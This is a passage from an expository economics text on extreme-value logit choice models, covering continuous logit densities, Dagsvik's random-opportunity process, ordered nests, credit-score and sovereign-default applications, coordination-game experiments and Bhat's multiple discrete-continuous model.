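This is the same as adding σ log m_i to the utility of level i. Splitting an interval in two now splits its weight, and levels that nobody wants have no effect. Mathematicians call these weights a reference measure. The drawback is that the weights depend on the units. Measuring the amounts in cents instead of dollars multiplies every weight by 100 and adds 4.6σ to the log-sum of entering. The modeler therefore has to decide how wide a range of amounts should get the same weight as the single option of staying out.

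The third is to put the levels in a nest with a smaller scale σ_L, as in the nested logit. The person then enters with probability n^(σ_L/σ)/(1 + n^(σ_L/σ)).

| Levels | No correction | Nested, σ_L = 0.1σ | σ log n subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

Nesting slows the drift without stopping it, so it works best together with one of the other corrections.

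### From a grid to a density

Let the amount x range over an interval, with grid points a distance Δ apart and weights m(x)Δ. As Δ shrinks, the sum in the weighted logit becomes an integral, and the probability of each point divided by Δ becomes a density:

f(x) = m(x) exp(v(x)/σ) / ∫ m(s) exp(v(s)/σ) ds

This is the continuous logit. If x is the only choice and the grid is evenly spaced, the uncorrected logit approaches the same density with m constant, because n cancels. The uncorrected logit distorts probabilities only if the spacing is uneven or the person also chooses something else, such as whether to enter.

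With a constant m, however, the predictions depend on which variable describes the choice. Levels evenly spaced in log x give a density with an extra factor of 1/x compared with levels evenly spaced in x. Similarly, a model of fuel economy in miles per gallon will give different predictions from one in gallons per mile, even with the same utilities and the same σ.

Now suppose that utility falls off quadratically around a best amount x*, so that v(x) = −k(x − x*)²/2, with m constant. If x can be any real number,

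f(x) ∝ exp(−k(x − x*)²/(2σ))

which is a normal density with mean x* and variance σ/k. The more sharply utility falls, the closer people stay to the optimum. If a worker's ideal week is 40 hours, σ = 1 and k = 0.04, hours have a standard deviation of 5. The average loss of systematic utility is k/2 times the variance, or σ/2, whatever the value of k.

A bound on x cuts off one side of the bell curve and moves the average away from the optimum. Consider a household that would ideally save nothing and cannot borrow. Its saving follows the upper half of the normal density, with an average of 0.80√(σ/k). If the ideal amount is one standard deviation above the bound, average saving exceeds the ideal by 0.29 standard deviations, and if it is two above, by 0.06. A modeler could mistake this extra saving for caution about the future. For a household at the bound, the extra saving is proportional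 to √σ, so σ has to fall by a factor of 100 to reduce it by a factor of ten.

### Opportunities that arrive at random

The density is a limit of grid models. Giving every real number its own independent Gumbel shock would not produce it, because infinitely many independent draws have no upper bound, so there would be no best amount.

Dagsvik (1994), in *Discrete and Continuous Choice, Max-Stable Processes, and Independence from Irrelevant Attributes*, replaces the shocks with a random list of opportunities. The details here follow the discussion paper, Dagsvik (1993). Each opportunity has an amount x and a shock ε. The list is a Poisson process, so the numbers of opportunities in separate regions are independent. The expected number with an amount in a short interval dx and a shock above b is

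μ g(x) dx · exp(−b)

Here g is the density of amounts among the available opportunities, and μ measures how plentiful they are. The list contains infinitely many opportunities, but only finitely many have shocks above any given level, so a best one exists.

An opportunity gives utility above u if its shock exceeds (u − v(x))/σ. The probability that a Poisson process puts no points in a region is exp(−expected number). The probability that nothing in a set A of amounts beats u is therefore

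exp(−μ exp(−u/σ) ∫_A exp(v(x)/σ) g(x) dx)

This is a Gumbel distribution function with scale σ. The best opportunity in A and the best one outside it are independent, because they come from separate regions. Choosing between them is thus a logit with two options, and

Pr(x in A) = ∫_A exp(v(x)/σ) g(x) dx / ∫ exp(v(x)/σ) g(x) dx

The continuous logit now holds exactly, with g as the reference measure. Dagsvik also proves a converse similar to Yellott's. Given the Poisson setup, a continuous version of IIA holds only if the shocks have exponential intensities.

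In Dagsvik's labor supply example, each opportunity is a job with fixed hours and a fixed wage. Suppose 60% of the available jobs are for 40 hours and the rest are for 30, and workers like both equally. Then 60% of workers have 40-hour jobs. An analyst who ignored g would conclude that 40 hours is better by σ log 1.5, or 0.41σ. From choices alone, the analyst can identify only the product of g and exp(v/σ), so separating the two requires outside evidence. For housing, Dagsvik suggests using statistics on how many houses of each kind exist.

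The parameter μ cancels when people only choose among jobs, but matters when they can also stay out of work. If a recession halves the number of jobs, the log-sum of working falls by σ log 2. The same term caused trouble on the grid, but here it reflects a real fall in the number of jobs.

In *A\* Sampling* (2014), Chris Maddison, Daniel Tarlow and Tom Minka call this construction a Gumbel process and use it to sample from complicated continuous distributions. To simulate it with μ = 1, draw independent exponential variables with mean 1 and add them up one at a time. The shocks, in descending order, are minus the logarithms of the running totals, and each is paired with an amount drawn from g. The program can stop once the next shock plus the highest possible v is less than the best sum of v and shock found so far.

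Another route to the same density has no shocks attached to amounts at all. Anderson, Goeree and Holt, in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004), describe people who keep adjusting toward higher payoffs, with normally distributed errors. Suppose that x drifts at the rate v′(x), with noise of variance s² per unit of time. The distribution stops changing when the drift toward better amounts balances the spreading caused by the noise:

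v′(x) f(x) = (s²/2) f′(x)

The solution is f(x) ∝ exp(2v(x)/s²), a continuous logit with σ = s²/2. The reference measure is constant because the noise has the same variance at every x. If the size of people's errors were instead proportional to x, the measure would be constant in log x.

### Neighboring levels are alike

A worker with unrecorded reasons for wanting a 30-hour week would probably like 31 hours nearly as much. Independent shocks rule out this connection between nearby levels and imply IIA across levels.

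In 1987 Kenneth Small proposed a model for ordered options that puts each level in two overlapping nests, one with the level below and one with the level above. The nest of levels r − 1 and r has weight

N_r = [½ exp(v_{r−1}/(ρσ)) + ½ exp(v_r/(ρσ))]^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller ρ makes neighbors more alike. The probability of a nest is its share of the total weight, and the choice within it is a logit with scale ρσ. The lowest and highest levels also have nests of their own, with one term missing from the bracket. The table applies the model to five equally good working weeks with ρ = 0.25, and then removes the 30-hour week. The last column starts from the same shares but applies IIA.

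| Weekly hours | Before | After, ordered model | After, plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| 30 | 17.6% | | |
| 40 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

In the ordered model, most of the people who worked 30 hours move to 20 or 40. (The extreme levels start with larger shares because each has only one close competitor.)

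This is better, but it does not solve the grid problem. With n equally good levels, the log-sum is σ log(n − 1 + 2^(1−ρ)), which still grows without limit as n rises. The nests link adjacent grid points, which are closer together on a finer grid. Stable results require the correlation to depend on the distance between two amounts, not on the number of grid steps between them.

Dagsvik's general model has this feature. Suppose that each opportunity has an attribute t, and that the person chooses both an opportunity and an amount x, with utility v(x, t) + σε. A family might choose among holidays, each with its own ideal budget t, and also decide how much to spend. Let U(x) be the utility of the best holiday for a family that spends x. The same holidays are available at $500 and $510, so U(500) and U(510) will be close. The utilities at any list of amounts have the joint distribution

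Pr(U(x_1) ≤ u_1, …, U(x_n) ≤ u_n) = exp(−μ ∫ max_j exp((v(x_j, t) − u_j)/σ) g(t) dt)

Each U(x) is Gumbel on its own, and the random function U is a max-stable process. Earlier work by Cosslett (1988) and Resnick and Roy (1991) assumed that utility was such a process, while Dagsvik derives this from conditions on behavior.

Suppose σ = μ = 1, ideal budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (in thousands of dollars) and v(x, t) = −10(x − t)². Staying home is worth 0 plus its own Gumbel shock. If the only budget on the grid is $500, the family takes a holiday 35% of the time. The probability rises to 45% with two budgets, $250 and $750, to 49.8% with ten evenly spaced budgets, and to 50.0% with a hundred. It levels off because extra grid points raise it only by letting the family spend closer to the ideal amount. The drawback is that the modeler has to specify how utility depends on an attribute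 that nobody observes.

### Credit scores and what lenders infer

*A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score* (Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, 2020; published in Econometrica in 2023) puts extreme value shocks on every financial action a household can take. A household chooses its assets for next year or, if it has debt, can default instead. Households differ in patience, which lenders cannot see. Impatient households borrow and default more, so lenders use past actions to update the probability that a household is patient. A household's credit score stands in for this probability.

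Suppose a lender thinks a household is patient with probability s, and then sees action a. If patient households take this action with probability P_H(a) and impatient ones with probability P_L(a), Bayes' rule gives the new probability

s P_H(a) / [s P_H(a) + (1 − s) P_L(a)]

If neither type ever takes the action, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The modeler would then have to invent beliefs for that case, and different beliefs can support different equilibria. With Gumbel shocks, every affordable action has a positive probability, so the formula is always defined. Ríos Rull (2022), in *Course in Heterogeneity*, adds that both types sometimes take the same action, so lenders never become certain of a borrower's type.

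What a lender infers from a rare action depends heavily on the shape of the Gumbel tail. Suppose some action is 10 scale units worse than the best one for patient households and 12 units worse for impatient ones. Almost nobody takes it, but patient households are about e², or 7.4, times as likely to do so. A lender who started at 28%, the estimated share of patient households among newcomers, would move to 74% after seeing this action, even though it is practically a fluke.

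The asset grid in the *Supplement to "A Quantitative Theory of the Credit Score"* (Chatterjee, Corbae and colleagues, 2023) has 50 levels of debt and 130 levels of savings, bunched near zero. About half the debt levels are below 0.1% of median annual earnings. Without a correction, a household indifferent among all debts would choose one of these tiny loans about half the time. The model therefore weights each asset level by the range of current consumption it covers, measured between the midpoints to its neighbors. If all loans carry the same interest rate, the tiny loans then get less than 1% of the weight on debt. Default is a separate option outside the nest of asset levels.

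They also lower the shocks on defaulting and repaying by σ log 2, where σ is the scale for that choice. Otherwise households would have a reason to go into debt just to gain a second option. The correction is exact only if the two options are equally good. A debtor who would never default loses σ log 2 a year compared with a saver. At the estimated σ of about 0.0034, this is equivalent to losing roughly 0.2% of a year's consumption for someone who consumes the median earnings, so the distortion is small here.

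The estimated shocks are small enough that default was the most likely action for 87% of defaulters. Ríos Rull reports that banning lenders from tracking past behavior would leave new households worse off by the equivalent of 0.5% of consumption on average. Larger shocks would make actions less informative about patience, so this estimate also depends on σ.

### Government debt and faster computation

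Models of government default use such shocks because the calculations may otherwise never converge. When a government issues long-term bonds, their price depends on how much it will borrow later, which in turn depends on the price. A program guesses the prices, finds the best debt level on the grid, updates the prices and repeats. A tiny change in prices can move the best level to another grid point, which makes the next prices jump, and the program can keep cycling through the same prices. With shocks, the probability of each debt level changes smoothly with the prices.

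Gordon found that without shocks, such a model failed to converge after 2,500 rounds, even with damping that moved the later rounds less than 5% of the way to the new values. With σ = 0.0001 it converged without damping, and with σ = 0.000001 it needed damping. Satyajit Chatterjee and Burcu Eyigungor instead add a small continuous shock to national income, and Juan Carlos Hatchondo and Leonardo Martinez let debt vary continuously. *Quantitative properties of sovereign default models* (Hatchondo, Martinez and Sapriza, 2010) shows that without smoothing, evenly spaced grids need many points to avoid spurious results.

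Gordon and Guerron-Quintana put shocks on both the default decision and the debt level, each with a scale of 0.0003. They did not estimate this value from governments' behavior, but chose it to be small while still large enough for reliable convergence. In Gordon's model, only a government that repays gets shocks on debt levels, and the model does not correct for the number of levels, n. This gives repaying a bonus of at most 0.0006 in utility per period when σ = 0.0001 and n = 500.

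Shocks also slow each round down, because the program must compute the value of every choice in every state. With n of each, that is n² calculations. Gordon's algorithms avoid most of them by skipping choices with negligible probabilities. A level whose value is more than about 37σ below that of the best one has a probability under 10⁻¹⁶, too small to register when a computer adds it to 1. In a two-period saving problem with 100 levels of wealth and 100 choices, the program has to consider a little over half of the choices for a household in the middle of the wealth range when σ = 0.01, but only 7 when σ = 0.0001.

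To find the relevant choices without checking them all, the program uses two properties that many economic models have:

1. Richer households save more. If a low level of saving is irrelevant for one household, it is also irrelevant for every richer one, and the reverse holds for high levels. The program solves for the poorest and richest households, then for the one halfway between, and keeps halving the gaps.
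2. Utility has a single peak. For each household, the program finds the best level and moves outward in both directions until the probabilities become negligible.

When σ is small, either property alone cuts the work to about n log n calculations, and both together cut it to a number proportional to n. With 500 levels, the algorithms were up to 200 times faster than doing every calculation.

Gordon also looked for the σ that gives the most accurate solution to a standard model of saving, judged by how closely consumption satisfies the Euler equation. The best of the values tried was 0.1 with 100 grid points, 0.01 with 250 and 0.001 with 1,000. A grid of 250 points with the best σ was about four times as accurate as one of 1,000 points with no shocks. Across these three cases σ log n falls from 0.46 to 0.055 to 0.007, so shrinking σ as the grid grows also removes the grid bias.

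### Effort when the weakest link counts

Continuous logit choices also give sharp predictions in some games where Nash equilibrium gives almost none. Suppose two people each choose an effort x between 110 and 170 cents, and each earns the smaller of the two efforts minus c times their own. If c is between 0 and 1, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose the same effort, whatever that effort is. Working harder than the partner costs more without raising the minimum, and working less lowers the minimum by more than it saves. The set of equilibria in which nobody randomizes is the same for every c in this range.

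Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, apply the logit. Let F be the distribution of the partner's effort and f its density. A little more effort raises the minimum only if the partner is working harder, which has probability 1 − F(x), and it always costs c. The slope of the expected payoff is therefore 1 − F(x) − c. If both players follow the same continuous logit, then

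σ f′(x) = f(x) [1 − F(x) − c]

The equilibrium is unique, and a higher cost shifts the whole distribution of effort downward. Integrating both sides over the range gives

σ [f(170) − f(110)] = 1/2 − c

so the top of the range is more likely than the bottom exactly when c is below 1/2. Going one cent above the partner costs c, while going one cent below costs 1 − c. When c is small, erring upward is cheaper, and players who expect such errors raise their own effort. As σ falls to zero, everyone chooses 170 if c < 1/2 and 110 if c > 1/2.

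In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) tested this on 60 students at the University of Virginia, who played ten rounds with changing partners. Average effort started near 140, the midpoint of the range, at both costs, but clearly differed between them by the fifth round. Goeree and Holt divided the range into one-cent steps and estimated σ at 7.4 cents from the last three rounds. Using steps is harmless here because they are even and there is no outside option. They then used the same σ to predict behavior in three-player games, including one in which payoffs depend on the median effort instead of the minimum.

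| Game | Cost c | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, minimum | 0.25 | 154 | 159 |
| Two players, minimum | 0.75 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Three players, median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Three players, median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The first two rows test the model only weakly, because σ was estimated from the same data, though one number had to fit both averages. The other rows are real predictions, and they get the direction right but understate how far people move from the middle. In a three-player minimum game with c = 0.1, the model predicted 154, but play stayed at the upper limit after round 7. Groups also differed a lot, and an equilibrium model can't explain differences that come from a group's history. The three groups with c = 0.75 averaged 131, 112 and 135, probably because one of them had a discouraging start.

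The limit as σ goes to zero also depends on the form of the payoffs. *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* shows that with a quadratic payoff function, logit play approaches the most efficient equilibrium, even when payoffs depend on the minimum effort.

### Buying several goods at once

In all of these models, the person ends up with one option and one amount. Chandra Bhat's multiple discrete-continuous extreme value model, the standard one for people who use several options at once, puts the shocks on marginal utilities. In a simple version, amounts x_i of the goods give utility

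Σ_i ψ_i log(x_i + 1), with ψ_i = exp(a_i + σε_i)

and the person divides a fixed budget among them. The marginal utility of good i is ψ_i/(x_i + 1). It starts at ψ_i, a finite number, so the person may buy none of a good whose shock is low. All the goods the person does buy have the same marginal utility per dollar.

Suppose there are two goods with prices of 1, a budget of 10, σ = 1 and a_1 = a_2 = 0. The person buys only good 1 if ψ_2 is at most ψ_1/11, the marginal utility of good 1 after buying ten units. The difference between two Gumbel shocks is logistic, so this happens with probability 1/(1 + 11), or 1/12. The probability of buying only good 2 is also 1/12. In the remaining 10/12 of cases the person buys both, and the amount of good 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The same two shocks determine which goods the person buys and how much of each, without restricting the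 quantities to a grid.

For longer lists the model still has a closed formula. Let V_i = a_i − log(x_i + 1) − log p_i, where p_i is the price. If the person buys positive amounts of M goods, the probability density of those amounts is

(M − 1)! · Π exp(V_i/σ) / (Σ_k exp(V_k/σ))^M

times a term that converts shocks into amounts. The product runs over the goods the person buys and the sum over all goods. When M = 1, the formula reduces to the logit. One limitation is that a single shock governs both whether a household buys a good and how much it buys. If some households never burn wood but those who do burn a lot of it, the model may fit badly.

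The table compares the places where a modeler can put the shocks.

| Where the shock sits | What it randomizes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| On each discrete option | Which option; the amount follows exactly | The amount is predictable once the option is known, or measurement error can explain the rest |
| On each grid level, independently | The option and the level | Smoothing a computation, with weights for the grid and a small σ |
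| On randomly arriving opportunities | Which opportunity, and with it the amount | Amounts come attached to jobs, houses or similar offers |
| On levels, with correlation between neighbors | The level, with close substitutes nearby | Predicting where people go when some amounts become unavailable or costly |
| In the adjustment of the amount | The amount, around a drift toward higher payoffs | People find good amounts by trial and error, as in repeated games |
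| On the marginal utility of each good | Which goods, and how much of each | People buy several goods at once from a known budget |
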